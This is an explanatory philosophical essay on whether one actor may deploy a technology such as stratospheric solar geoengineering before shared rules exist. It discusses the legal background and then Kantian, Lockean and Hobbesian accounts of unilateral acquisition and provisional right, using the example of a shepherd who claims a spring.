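# Justifying the unilateral deployment of powerful technologies before shared rules exist

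## What does it mean to deploy a technology before shared rules exist?

Solar geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, mainly by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. No country does it at scale today, but a single state could probably afford to start. Doing so would affect every other country, and no international body has the power to permit or forbid it. Political philosophers have long asked whether one party may change everyone's situation when no common authority exists to decide the matter, and solar geoengineering is a good present-day case.

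The idea comes from volcanoes. Sulphur dioxide that reaches the stratosphere forms tiny sulphate droplets that reflect part of the incoming sunlight. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about twenty million tons of the gas and cooled the world by roughly 0.5°C over the next year (Martin and Moore, 2025, *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*). Aircraft flying at about twenty kilometres could do something similar on purpose. The particles typically stay up for only 12 to 18 months, so someone has to keep replacing them (Roberts, 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*). If the flights stopped while greenhouse gas concentrations were still high, the suppressed warming would return quickly, an effect climate scientists call termination shock.

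The flights needed to release cooling particles would be relatively cheap. Martin and Moore cite a 2018 study by Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner, which estimated an average cost of about $2.25 billion a year over the first fifteen years, assuming four thousand flights in the first year and more in each year after. By comparison, making the aviation industry alone carbon neutral by 2050 would take an investment of some $5 trillion. But the $2.25 billion covers only the operation of the programme, not the damage it would do elsewhere. In models of a programme big enough to offset a doubling of greenhouse gases, monsoons are disrupted and conditions become drier in the Amazon, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. The UN (2025) points out in a brief on the risks that even a perfectly even spread of particles would have uneven regional effects. Economists call this a "free-driver" problem, the reverse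 of free-riding, because whoever most wants the cooling can have it at low cost and leave much of the harm to others.

International law does little to stop this. No treaty deals with stratospheric spraying as such. The 1977 convention on environmental modification bars its parties from using such techniques as weapons but does not restrict peaceful uses. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments allow no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until scientists had studied the risks. Martin and Moore point out that the decision creates no binding obligation, and the United States never joined the biodiversity convention. Inside Climate News' *UN Sessions on Solar Geoengineering Trigger Unease* therefore overstates the decision's force by calling it a de facto ban with an exception for small-scale research.

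Customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, offers more protection in principle. A state planning something that risks significant harm abroad has to assess the risk, notify the countries in danger and consult them in good faith. However, courts mostly hear such cases after the harm is done, and a country whose monsoon had shifted would have to prove that the programme caused the shift. States may forbid flights in their own airspace, but CFG's *International law and SAI deployment*, a think-tank factsheet, notes that this power does not extend over the high seas.

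Some governments have begun to ask for more rules. *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (Church, 2026) reports that the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026, though Council conclusions of this kind do not bind any state. Shared rules are missing partly because other governments prefer not to have them. Legal Planet's *the global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024) describes American delegates at the UN Environment Assembly resisting any governance until the science was further along, and attributes this to great powers' wish to preserve their freedom of action.

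### Who acts, and on whom

Unilateral deployment means putting a technology to use on one actor's own decision, without authority from those it affects. An actor that does this before shared rules exist is a first mover. An affected party is any person or group whose safety, holdings or options the deployment changes, whether or not they agreed to it. Affected parties include those who benefit, such as residents of a city whose heatwaves ease, and people not yet born, who would inherit a programme they could not safely switch off. A shared regime would be a set of rules binding both the first mover and the affected parties, with a body to apply them.

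The boundary between research and deployment is not always obvious. *Solar Radiation Modification* (Biller-Andorno, Patrão Neves and colleagues, 2024), an ethics opinion for the European Commission, separates laboratory work and modelling from small outdoor experiments, and both of these from large-scale use and its aftermath. It defines large-scale deployment as any experiment or application that could have effects beyond the place where it happens, so a release can count as deployment even if it is called an experiment.

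By that test, the outdoor work now under way is research. Small experiments release between a kilogram and a tonne of material, according to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office. Intermediate ones would release up to 1,000 tonnes, far less than Pinatubo's twenty million. Make Sunsets, a Californian company that sells "cooling credits" and says it has released 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide, is harder to classify. Its purpose is deployment, but LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports that the quantities are too small to benefit the climate measurably. (A better-funded company, Stardust, has raised $60 million.) After the Make Sunsets balloons went up over Mexico, the Mexican government banned the practice above its territory. No public authority exists that could do the same for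 the stratosphere as a whole.

For the largest experiments, the distinction between research and deployment may disappear. Church, who campaigns against solar geoengineering, argues that nobody can test its effects without running it at large scale for a long time. Biller-Andorno and colleagues are less hostile, but they also call large outdoor experiments a slippery slope to deployment. If they are right, an actor cannot finish the research before asking permission to deploy, because the final experiment would already be a deployment. Some opponents want to stop research much earlier. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* objects to the UN Environment Programme's support for more research, including outdoor experiments. The worry about where such research leads is reasonable, but a one-ton release does not itself change anybody's climate, so opposing it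 requires a different argument from the one against planet-wide spraying.

The term "unilateral" also needs care, because the first mover could be a group. Joshua Horton thinks the fear of a state acting alone is exaggerated, since states mainly need to coordinate over geoengineering and all of them gain by doing it together. Scott Barrett adds that one country would struggle to keep a programme going for long. Martin and Moore reply that Horton assumes states agree on wanting the cooling at all, which is the point in dispute. They also think a small state could have a cynical reason to start a programme it cannot sustain, because other states would then have to take it over to avoid the termination shock.

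Their reply seems right about the incentives, but the moral question does not depend on it. Five states that reach an agreement without the sixth are still acting unilaterally toward it, so this report also calls them a first mover. A coalition may be better informed and steadier than a single government, but it becomes a shared regime only when the affected parties have a place in it and its rules bind members and outsiders on the same terms.

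### Three things "justified" can mean

The government of a country where heat and humidity now exceed what a human body can survive on some days each year might plead for a global agreement, fail to get one, and start spraying aerosols to cool the planet. Someone who calls this justified could mean that the government does no wrong (permission), that other states must not interfere (protection), or that other states must comply with its decision (authority). The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) draws closely related distinctions between a privilege to act, a claim on other people's conduct, and a power to change other people's duties.

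A government can be permitted to deploy a technology without other states having a duty to let it. Suppose the government has such permission, having taken every care, and that thousands of its people would otherwise have died. The rains then fail in a neighbouring country, which closes its airspace to the spraying aircraft and sends up jets to turn back any that still come. The first government's innocence doesn't settle whether the neighbour has wronged it. The neighbour is protecting its harvest for much the same sort of reason, and both may be blameless, like two people reaching for the last lifejacket. Each may take it, and neither has to leave it for the other. Such a clash could actually happen, since Martin and Moore expect that states might well use force against a lone programme.

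Claiming authority over other states requires still more justification. Suppose nobody interferes, and the first mover then announces that no other state may spray and that all of them should share the cost. Its good reasons for starting don't give anyone a duty to obey. Termination shock complicates this a little. If the first mover went bankrupt after ten years, other states might have to keep the aircraft flying, and might even have a moral duty to do so. But they would owe that duty to the people whom a sudden rebound in temperature would harm. The first mover would have no right to command them just because its decision had created the danger.

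Protection can also hold without permission. A government might be wrong to spray, but its neighbours would still be wrong to bomb its airfields if the bombing would kill more people than the drought. It helps to ask which of the three an argument supports. A government that points to its dying citizens has given a reason to think it does no wrong, but it has not yet given a farmer abroad a reason to put up with the result.

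### The state of nature in Hobbes, Locke and Kant

How far any of this holds depends on what parties owe one another when their actions affect each other but no common authority settles their disputes. Philosophers call this condition the state of nature. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Immanuel Kant each described it first among individuals and then said that sovereign states are in it too. None of them wrote about anything like solar geoengineering, so applying their accounts to it is an inference.

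In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that without a power to keep everyone in awe, people live in a condition of war, by which he means a standing readiness to fight, not constant battle. Each person has a right of nature, a liberty to do whatever he judges will preserve his life, and this right extends to everything, including other people's bodies. Justice and injustice have no place in this condition, for "where no law, no injustice". A first mover therefore commits no injustice by deploying a technology, but neither does a neighbour that shoots down its aircraft. Everyone is permitted to act, but this permission carries no protection or authority. Hobbes also describes laws of nature, rules of reason that require people to seek peace. He thinks they always bind in conscience, but bind outward conduct only where a person can follow them without becoming prey to others. Even Hobbes might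 therefore consider a reckless first mover unreasonable, though not unjust.

Locke argues in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a moral law is in force before any government exists. Under this law, nobody ought to harm another in "life, health, liberty, or possessions", everyone may punish those who do, and the injured may also seek reparation. A first mover whose spraying ruined a neighbour's crops would, on the face of it, have wronged that neighbour, and the absence of a treaty would be no excuse. If the spraying harmed nobody, the first mover would be permitted to continue, and others would do wrong by stopping it. In either case, it would have no authority over others, since Locke thinks nobody comes under another's political power without consenting.

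Locke himself says that enforcement is the weak point. People are biased judges in their own cases, and the state of nature lacks a settled, known law, an impartial judge and a reliable power to enforce judgments. The first mover and its neighbour would each decide whether the spraying or the weather had caused the drought, and each could sincerely conclude that it was the one enforcing the law.

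Kant, in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, takes that problem to be deeper than bias. He holds that people in the state of nature have an innate right to freedom from being subject to another's choice, and that they can acquire things as their own. But their right to what they acquire is provisional, which means it has some force but stays open to challenge until public law settles it. Even well-meaning people will disagree about what right requires, and each will act on his own view because no judge's verdict binds them all. Kant therefore thinks that people who cannot avoid affecting one another have a duty to enter a civil condition, in which public law binds everyone and is enforced in everyone's name.

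On Kant's view, a first mover may have some standing to act, though it would take a separate argument to show that spraying the stratosphere is anything like acquiring a thing. It has no authority over others, because Kant holds that one party's will cannot place everyone else under a new obligation. It also shares the duty to end the lack of rules, so it cannot treat that lack as a lasting convenience.

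### Why waiting has victims too

A state that is unsure whether to deploy also takes a risk by waiting for a shared regime, because warming continues to harm people in the meantime. More than 61,000 people died of heat in Europe in the summer of 2022, according to a study that Martin and Moore cite. The world had warmed by 1.4°C by 2025, and POST puts it on course for around 2°C by 2050. Nobody can say how long the wait for common rules would be. According to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, the UN climate conference that closed in Turkey in November 2026 could not even agree on a common political text, although the final draft accepted that warming would pass 1.5°C within years.

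Cooling from spraying would prevent only some of those deaths, and sulphate pollution also kills people. Appealing to caution doesn't help decide whether to spray, because both sides do it. Under the UN climate convention, states should not postpone measures against climate change because they lack full scientific certainty. Supporters of spraying read that as a reason to act, while opponents say the uncertainty about spraying itself calls for restraint.

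Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and if they are right, that counts against deploying first. Waiting is also easier to reverse, because a government that has sprayed for decades cannot safely stop. These may be good reasons to wait, but they have to be weighed against the lives lost to heat in the meantime. The people who die from the heat have as little say in a decision to wait as a farmer whose monsoon rains shift has in a decision to spray.

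## Can one actor's decision bind everyone else?

Kant claims that one party's will cannot oblige everyone else, and he bases this claim on an account of how people come to own things. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein reconstructs the argument in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, chapter 6 of *Force and Freedom* (2009).

Suppose a shepherd finds a spring in a valley that nobody owns. While she kneels to drink, nobody may shove her aside, because everyone already has a duty not to shove people. Then she puts up a fence and a sign claiming the spring. If that makes it hers, a traveller who arrives that night, when she is asleep ten miles away, must leave the water alone, even though he could drink it without touching her. He now has a duty that he didn't have that morning, because of something she did without asking him.

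Kant thinks a person can own a spring. If people could never own things, he argues, usable objects would be off limits, or anyone's use of them would depend on what other people happened to want. Requiring the shepherd to get everyone's consent first would be no better, since any private person could then veto her plans. So she may act on her own initiative. But the traveller's duty still needs explaining, because "a unilateral will cannot put others under an obligation they would not otherwise have".

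Kant's explanation has three steps. First, the shepherd takes control of the spring. Second, she signals that she means to keep others out. Third, her claim must count as the act of a general will, which makes it a law for everyone to respect her choice. Only the third step gives the traveller a duty. The general will is omnilateral, meaning it is the united will of everyone, including the traveller.

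Ripstein compares this to the rules that let people make contracts and wills, which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called power-conferring rules. Someone who writes a will can decide what happens to her house after her death only because the law gives her that power. Similarly, the shepherd can decide on her own to bind the traveller, but only because a public rule gives that power to anyone who finds a spring. She could not have created the power herself.

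The seventeenth-century natural lawyers Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf looked for the authorisation in an agreement among people who held the earth in common and divided it into private property. Ripstein replies that those people could bind the traveller only if they already had authority over their descendants, and that authority is what needs explaining. A hypothetical agreement doesn't help either, since nobody may hold the traveller to a bargain just because he would have been sensible to make it. Nor does he have to join an arrangement because it is good for him. Ripstein applies this to social conventions and public policy as well as to property. By inference, a first mover can't bind others by pointing to benefits for everyone.

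The traveller never consented to a legislature either. On Ripstein's reading, this matters less because a legislature makes law in everyone's name and its rules limit the shepherd too. The argument is most vulnerable in assuming that a real body can act for everyone.

### Three problems that good people would still have

The shepherd's lack of power to bind the traveller is one of three defects that Ripstein finds in the state of nature. Kant thinks people would face these defects "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be", so the defects do not depend on the bias that worried Locke.

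A legislature solves the problem of unilateral choice. It can give everyone the same power to acquire things, and it can attach conditions, such as setting aside some land as a nature reserve for future generations. It cannot forbid ownership altogether, for the reason Kant gives at the start.

Enforcement would be a problem even if everyone agreed that the shepherd owned the spring and the traveller owned his mule. Kant holds that the shepherd has no enforceable duty to leave the mule alone unless she has some assurance that the traveller will leave the spring alone. Otherwise she would be holding back for his benefit while he remained free to take what is hers, and she doesn't have to wait until he has robbed her before she objects. Hobbes had a similar worry, that whoever keeps a bargain first will be cheated and lose out, whereas Kant is concerned with what one person may force another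 to do. If the shepherd drives the traveller away from the water, she is using private force, and he may resist it. Even kind people have this problem, because neither has a duty to assume that the other is kind. They need an executive that guarantees a remedy. The traveller's right to his mule then survives a theft, because whoever takes it has to give it back or pay for it.

Disputed cases need a court. The fence shows that the shepherd has taken something, but not whether that includes the stream below the spring, or whether the traveller may dig a well nearby that lowers the water. Two honest people can disagree about this, and neither has to defer to the other's judgement. Telling each of them to try their best isn't enough, because if the shepherd's duty of care reached only as far as she thought it did, the traveller's safety would depend on her opinion. A court can be mistaken, but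 unlike either party, it has the authority to end the dispute.

One might object that people act on their own judgement because they think it is correct, not because it is theirs. *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant's Argument for Rule by Law* (2021) treats this as a powerful objection to the Kantian view. A Kantian can answer that the other side also thinks its judgement is correct, and if both act on what they believe, whoever is stronger or acts first prevails. The shepherd may well be right about the groundwater, but the traveller gives way because of the shepherd's fence.

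Ripstein insists that the three problems are separate, so solving two leaves the third. The political philosopher Billy Christmas disagrees in *Against Kantian Statism* (2021), arguing that the problems of unilateral choice and enforcement both depend on uncertainty about who owns what, and that social conventions can remove this uncertainty without a state. For example, a valley might have an old custom about springs that everyone understands. Ripstein would presumably reply that horses and islands already have clear boundaries, and that people can know exactly what someone is claiming and still ask why the claim should bind them. That seems right about unilateral choice, though a firm custom could do much to reassure the shepherd about the traveller.

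Ripstein also doubts that any private association could replace these institutions, since it has only the powers its members give it. Ten shepherds can agree that the spring belongs to one of them, and that may settle the matter among the ten, but it doesn't bind the traveller. Any of the ten may also withdraw when their purposes change, and Kant thinks the same of alliances between states.

### Locke's first taker

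Locke would find this far too demanding. In the *Second Treatise*, people acquire unowned things by working on them, so long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A shepherd who clears and fences one spring in a valley full of them wrongs nobody and needs no one's permission. Locke says that if people had needed the consent of all mankind before gathering acorns, they would have starved despite the plenty around them. Owens (2026) observes in *Liberty, Equality, Authority* that Locke's state of nature already contains possessions. People set up government later to protect what they own.

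This view has much in its favor. It explains why people rarely object when someone takes a little, and it lets hungry people take food without waiting for a legislature to approve. The proviso also becomes stricter as resources become scarce, so a shepherd who fences off the only spring within a day's walk violates it.

Ripstein replies that the proviso limits how much a duty can burden other people but doesn't explain how the shepherd could impose the duty at all. Suppose a stranger orders a man never to whistle on Tuesdays, and the man never whistles anyway. The order doesn't burden him, but he can still ask what right the stranger has to give it. Even Van der Vossen, who defends Locke, says in *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation* (2015) that the worry concerns authority, not material goods or well-being, and so leaving enough for others cannot meet it. Compensating them cannot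 meet it either. The proviso may still be a good rule about how much anyone should take, and a legislature might adopt something like it.

### Changing the world and changing people's duties

A. John Simmons, an American philosopher sympathetic to Locke, argues that people routinely impose duties on one another and no one finds it strange. Ripstein quotes his examples of occupying a public tennis court to practise a serve, registering a patent before competitors can, and buying a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Simmons also mentions making a will and leading children on a nature walk along trails where others go for solitude. He sees no great difference between these acts and taking unowned goods.

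Ripstein answers that the tennis court, the patent and the will all depend on public institutions. A private person cannot grant a patent, and nobody could have a right to use a public court if no public authority provided one. In these cases the authorisation Kant asks for is already in place. Buying the stamp and leading the walk create no new duties. The other collectors already had a duty not to take the stamp from its previous owner, and they have lost only the hope of buying it. The walkers who wanted solitude are disappointed, but they have no new duty.

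Ripstein distinguishes between changing the world in which other people act and placing them under new obligations. Everyone who moves, buys or builds changes the world for others, and nobody needs special authority to do that, but placing others under even a light new obligation does require authority.

Changing the world can still wrong people. If the shepherd dams the stream and the water injures the traveller, she may have wronged him even if no legislature has said so, because his right to his own body is innate. But Ripstein argues that the traveller could not enforce a claim for damages in the state of nature, because nobody has settled who owns whatever the shepherd would have to hand over. It is harder to say whether a government wrongs people in other countries when it alters their weather, because it changes their world on a scale that no shepherd could.

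Van der Vossen's defence of Locke accepts the distinction but puts taking property on the harmless side of it. In his first example, Andy stops shaving his head and grows his hair. Beth now has a duty not to touch Andy's hair, but only because she already had a duty not to touch Andy. Van der Vossen calls this duty-alteration. If Andy had given Beth permission to touch him and then withdrew it, he would revive a duty she had before, which is duty-activation. Andy would be claiming to legislate for Beth only if he made up a wholly new duty for her because he wanted it. Van der Vossen calls this duty-creation, and he agrees with the Kantians that nobody has such a power over an equal.

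He argues that taking unowned land is like growing hair. In his view, everyone has always had a conditional duty to respect anyone who properly takes an unowned thing as its owner. The shepherd's fence meets that condition without creating a new duty, so the traveller must keep away from the spring because of the duty he already had.

Much then depends on whether people have this conditional duty. Without a test for such duties, someone could claim that everyone has a standing duty to obey whoever first declares himself king. Van der Vossen takes his test from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is reason enough to place others under a duty. People need secure control of things to survive and carry out their projects, and van der Vossen argues that they also have an interest in being able to get that control by acting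 alone.

These interests are important, and Kant starts from a similar thought when he says that people must be able to own things. But van der Vossen's conditional right leaves open what kind of act counts as taking something, a question he has tried to answer elsewhere. The traveller may well have a duty to respect whatever the shepherd has properly taken without having a duty to accept her view of what that is. So even if van der Vossen's argument solves the problem of unilateral choice, the valley may still need a court to decide what has been properly taken.

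### Is founding a state any less one-sided?

If only a public authority can authorise new duties, somebody has to set one up. Christmas (2025), in *Property, Authority, and Unavoidable Unilateralism*, argues that this leaves Kantians in much the same position as Locke's first taker. An omnilateral will cannot create itself, so where none exists, particular people have to act without everyone's authority to begin creating one. If the shepherd has no right to fix the boundary of her own spring, it is hard to see how she could have a right to set up a court that fixes everybody's boundaries.

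Kant replies that anyone who can own things must also be allowed to force the people they come into conflict with over ownership "to enter along with him into a civil constitution". Because the owner must enter too, the shepherd who makes the traveller come to court requires both of them to accept a judge's decision, whereas fencing the spring requires him to defer to her choice. Ripstein concludes that forcing the traveller into court is consistent with his freedom, because it secures his rights too, and that he would wrong her by resisting.

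Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, reject the reply. They defend anarchism on Kantian grounds and read Kant as saying that nobody in the state of nature has to respect what others possess. If so, they argue, the shepherd's claim to the spring gives the traveller no duties, not even a duty to join a state. Some Kantians respond that by claiming a thing, a person commits herself to a system that protects everyone's claims. Slenzok and Trzcionka answer that if others may enforce this commitment, they must already hold a full right against her, the kind of right Kant is supposed to deny. The strength of this objection depends on what a provisional right is, which Kantians dispute.

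Slenzok and Trzcionka also doubt that a legislature expresses the will of all. Its members are individuals like any others, they can change the law whenever they like, and Kant himself says that nobody may coerce the head of state. Slenzok and Trzcionka would prefer a system in which the parties to a dispute choose their own judges and customs develop gradually from the decisions. They admit that a newcomer would still face customs he had never accepted, and that a state would arguably be better if anarchy led to chaos.

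Ripstein's account suggests an answer to the complaint about legislators. Officials act for the public only within the powers the law gives them, and a ruler who acts outside those powers is just another person using force. This explains what a state must be like to have authority, but not how the shepherd's own project becomes a state. *The Power of Public Positions*, which tries to help the Kantians, concedes that they haven't yet convincingly explained how institutions make the necessary difference.

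Suppose a second shepherd, at the other end of the valley, sets up a court with different rules, and both shepherds try to make the traveller submit. Kant's reply may permit each of them to bring him under public law, but it doesn't settle which court he should obey. In *No right to unilaterally claim your territory*, Huber argues more generally that Kantian defences of the state cannot show that a particular state has legitimate authority by showing that some legitimate authority must exist.

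The Kantian reply therefore succeeds only in part. Founding a court differs from fencing a spring because the founder has to obey the judge too. But while the court is still her own creation, she has no authority to dictate its rules to the traveller. At most, she is permitted to start the court, and he would be wrong to stop her. Christmas similarly concludes that the earliest unilateral steps must be permissible, because people cannot reach a rightful condition without them, and he doesn't use his objection to condemn all states.

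That argument covers only the steps needed to get there. A shepherd who fences the spring and never lets anyone else judge her claim cannot appeal to it. States cannot simply use it either, because Kant treats them differently from individuals. As Ripstein notes, Kant concludes only that nations must bring their disputes before a court. That does not permit one nation to force the others under a common government.

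## What does a provisional right allow, and what does it demand?

The shepherd has fenced her spring and the traveller has arrived, but the valley still has no court. Kant says she holds the spring by a provisional right, one that public law has yet to settle. He also says her will alone cannot bind the traveller. If the traveller must not use the water, her will alone seems to have bound him. If he may use it, it is hard to see what makes her hold on the spring a right.

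Vujeva (2025), in *Kant on Provisional Property Rights and the Idea of General Will*, lists remarks by Kant that support opposing views of provisional property. Kant writes that nobody has to refrain from "encroaching on what another possesses" if the other person offers no equal assurance. But he also writes that a first taking can bind everyone to recognise it, "even though it is only unilateral". He describes the state in one place as only securing what people already have, and in another as allotting things to them.

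### Why Kant allows acquisition before law

Kant defends acquisition by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. Suppose that nobody could ever have a right to a spring, not merely that nobody owns it yet. Using the spring as one's own would then be wrong even when the use was compatible with everyone else's freedom, so a ban made in the name of freedom would contradict freedom. Kant thinks practical reason cannot impose such a ban. Its laws for outward conduct are formal, meaning that they concern only whether one person's choice can coexist with everyone else's, whatever the object chosen. They therefore give no ground for putting any usable thing permanently out of reach, and it must be possible for any such thing to belong to someone.

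On Kant's view, people would be left with very little if they could use the spring but nobody owned it. Innate right protects what a person is physically holding, because snatching an apple from her hand interferes with her body. Once she puts the apple down, she has no complaint under innate right if someone else eats it. The shepherd could drink tonight, but she couldn't count on water for her flock next week.

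Even so, the argument relies on a substantive assumption about what choice is for as well as on logic, as the Kant scholar Alice Pinheiro Walla accepts. She places the contradiction in the will rather than in thought. People can imagine a world in which nobody owns anything, but in her view they cannot will it, because choice exists for setting and pursuing ends, and people need things to do this. Someone who thinks people could pursue their ends well enough by sharing everything will find the argument less convincing.

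Tan (2025), in *What is Provisional Possession?*, stresses that Kant's argument shows only that it is possible to own things. It does not show that this spring is the shepherd's or that her fence is in the right place. Kant moves from the possibility of ownership to claims over particular things, such as her spring, in several passages of the *Doctrine of Right*. Scholars cite these passages by volume and page of the standard German edition.

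At 6:250, Kant says that someone who takes a piece of land makes a private choice, but her authority to do so also depends on an innate common possession of the earth's surface and on a general will that goes with it. This common possession is a relation among people who share one planet, not a commune that once existed. At 6:256-257, he defines provisionally rightful possession as possession "in anticipation of and preparation for" the civil condition. At 6:264, he distinguishes two titles, or legal grounds, for acquiring something. The empirical title is the physical act of taking the thing first, while the rational title can lie only in the idea of a will that unites everyone. The shepherd has the empirical title, but for the rational one she has to appeal to a will that nobody in the valley is yet entitled to speak for.

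### Does a permissive law excuse a wrong or confer a power?

Kant holds that any usable thing may belong to someone, and he says we can call this principle a permissive law. It lets people oblige everyone else not to use certain things because they took them first. He thinks this authority could never come from "mere concepts of right". His readers disagree about what kind of permission this is.

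The German philosopher Reinhard Brandt holds that a permissive law provisionally allows something that is otherwise forbidden. According to Brecher's *Kant on Permissive Law*, Brandt thinks people need such a permission to establish legal institutions. On this view, the shepherd wrongs the traveller when she shuts him out, but the law tolerates it, because there would never be a court if nobody could use force before one existed. Lea Ypi, a political theorist who applies the idea to states' claims to territory, adds that an act that conflicts with right may be justified while it is the only way to bring about a rightful order, but unjustified later, when other ways have become available.

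The legal philosopher Joachim Hruschka instead thinks a permissive law confers a power, as the law on wills does. Fencing an unowned spring is in itself neither required nor forbidden. Pinheiro Walla, who agrees with Hruschka, compares such acts to touching the tip of one's nose. There is no wrong to tolerate, and the permissive law gives the act a legal effect by putting other people under a duty. In her view, the need for this power follows from the indirect argument. If it must be possible to own things, and someone has to take them first, then there must be a power to bind others by being first. The resulting right is only provisional, because fully binding everyone requires the will of all.

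The dispute matters because only Brandt's and Ypi's reading lets a permissive law excuse a wrong that is the only way to reach a lawful order. Suppose the shepherd believes that the valley will never have a court until one person controls all its water. She drives the other herders from their springs and promises to set up a court next year. On Brandt's and Ypi's reading, she may have a defence, depending on whether this really was the only way. But if a permissive law only confers a power to acquire what nobody holds, she has no defence, since the other springs already had holders.

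Pinheiro Walla objects that permitting a wrong for the sake of right sounds strikingly consequentialist for Kant, as if good enough results could justify any means. She also follows the Kant scholar Bernd Ludwig, who thinks Kant once believed that violence must come before law but had given up this idea by the time he wrote the *Doctrine of Right*.

Brecher disagrees with both sides. He thinks a permissive law forbids an act in general but makes it fully permissible under conditions that the law itself states. Without such a law, the shepherd would wrong the traveller by keeping him from water she isn't physically holding. The law lets her do so without wronging him, so long as she was the first to take the spring, conforms to the idea of the general will and doesn't resist the founding of a state.

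Brecher and Hruschka disagree partly over the meaning of two German words. In the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that permissive laws, if there are any, would *nicht allemal* concern an indifferent act. Hruschka reads this as "not always", which allows permissive laws about some indifferent acts. Brecher reads it as "certainly not", because Kant goes on to say that an indifferent act would need no special law. Brecher seems right about the sentence, but the two men may also have different acts in mind. The shepherd's claim involves both building a fence, which is harmless enough, and driving a thirsty man away from it, which is not.

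In practice, Brecher's reading may be closer to Brandt's than it looks. In a listener's notes on Kant's lectures from the 1790s, Kant allows people in the state of nature to use force if they use it to establish law. Brandt reads this as a tolerated wrong and Brecher as no wrong at all, but on either reading they can go ahead. If the force was a tolerated wrong, they may still owe the victim an apology or compensation afterwards, which they may not owe if they had a genuine permission.

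### What may the shepherd demand tonight?

In *The provisionality of property rights in Kant's Doctrine of Right* (2020), the philosopher Rafeeq Hasan divides earlier accounts of provisional right into weak and strong ones and defends a third, which he calls anticipatory. The three accounts differ on what the shepherd and the traveller should do when the traveller arrives.

On the weak view, she can already make a rightful claim to the spring and lacks only security. She may demand that the traveller leave it alone, and he wrongs her if he drinks. When a court is set up, it should confirm what she has and protect it. Tan attributes this view, which is close to Locke's, to Hruschka and his co-author Sharon Byrd. But its defenders admit that her claim has no settled boundaries, so the traveller may honestly dispute whether it includes the stream below the fence.

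On the strong view, as Hasan describes it, she wrongs the traveller by claiming the spring, and he has no duty to stay away from it. He may not push her aside while she drinks, but he may fill his bottles when she goes home. If she comes back with a stick, he may resist. She can demand only that he join her in setting up a court. The court would be largely free to give the spring to either of them or have them share it.

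Vujeva thinks this description is unfair to Ripstein and the philosopher Katrin Flikschuh, two of the strong view's main defenders. He says they accept that the shepherd can have a valid claim and deny only that she has the authority to enforce it. On their view, she may tell the traveller that the spring is hers but may not chase him away.

On Hasan's own view, the woman's claim to the spring wrongs nobody, but it is made in anticipation of a condition in which people no longer decide such matters on their own. She may demand that the traveller go with her to a court, or help her found one. If he refuses, Vujeva explains, Hasan lets her defend the spring herself in the meantime. If he agrees, she has to put down the stick, so he can end her advantage whenever he likes by accepting a judge.

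Kant's text supports Hasan here. At 6:257, Kant writes that a person who is ready for the civil condition "resists with right those who are not willing to submit to it" and who interfere with what she holds. He grants that her will is as unilateral as theirs, but gives her the advantage because her claim is compatible with setting up a civil condition. On the weak view, the traveller's willingness to go to court shouldn't matter, and on the strong view she shouldn't be able to resist him with right at all.

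But anticipation doesn't explain how a court that doesn't exist, and perhaps never will, can give the shepherd's claim any force now. Vujeva accepts Hasan's account of what the shepherd may do but considers the explanation incomplete. He finds the rest in the united will that Kant attributes to everyone who shares the earth. He thinks this will is present in the state of nature as an idea of reason, before any legislature puts it into effect. It makes the shepherd's claim to the spring valid, though it doesn't make the spring her property.

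Byrd and Hruschka think this will is the same one that makes law in a state, so the state only has to protect ownership that people already have. Vujeva distinguishes the two and thinks only the state can turn her claim into a right of property, though how she came to hold the spring constrains the state to some extent. This helps with the oddity. An idea of reason may explain why her claim counts for something, but it does not make the claim any more definite, so the traveller cannot use it to work out where the fence should stand.

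Tan considers what a judge would later need to know. His example is a woman and a gold nugget, but it applies easily to the spring. If the shepherd merely sits beside the water, she has claimed nothing. If she is the first to claim it while sitting there, she possesses it in a sense that matters legally. Tan thinks she still possesses it in that sense after she walks away, even though she no longer physically holds it. He draws on Kant's concept of simply *having* a thing under one's control, regardless of where or when one touches it. The sign on her fence then lets a court see that she came first.

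Tan concludes that provisional possession is "not itself a right but rather the legal foundation for a right". He finds it inside states too, as when someone has contracted to buy a house but the transfer is not yet registered. Tan admits that Kant never expressly calls such cases provisional possession. Vujeva regards the concept as a theoretical tool that cannot supply the claim's moral force. If Tan is right, the shepherd seems to have something a future judge must take into account, but this falls short of a right to give the traveller orders tonight.

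### What must she do in return?

If the shepherd's advantage comes from being ready for law, she loses it when she stops being ready. Kant says that the favour she enjoys "does not extend beyond the point at which others" agree to establish a civil condition. She doesn't have to seek out people to found a court with, but when a dispute arises, it is reasonable to test her readiness by what she does. She should offer to let a judge decide before using force, and accept if the traveller offers first.

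This separates her from an owner in Locke's state of nature, who worked on the spring and left enough for others. That owner keeps the spring even if she refuses every judge. On the anticipatory reading, a shepherd who refuses every judge has no better claim to it than the traveller.

She also has to accept that the court may change her claim. It might move the fence, let others water their animals in dry months, or decide that she never controlled the stream below. If she agrees to go to court only on condition that the fence stays where it is, she has not submitted her claim to its judgement. Vujeva's view doesn't guarantee her the result she wants, but it gives her some protection, because it holds that the court ought to consider how she came to hold the spring.

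Kant says little about two people who are both willing to accept a judge. The shepherd and the traveller might agree to found a court that will take a year to set up, and meanwhile her flock and his mule both need water. Since each has accepted a judge, she can no longer drive him off and he can't simply take over the spring. They will probably have to make a temporary arrangement, and Kant gives no rule for who gives way if they can't agree on one.

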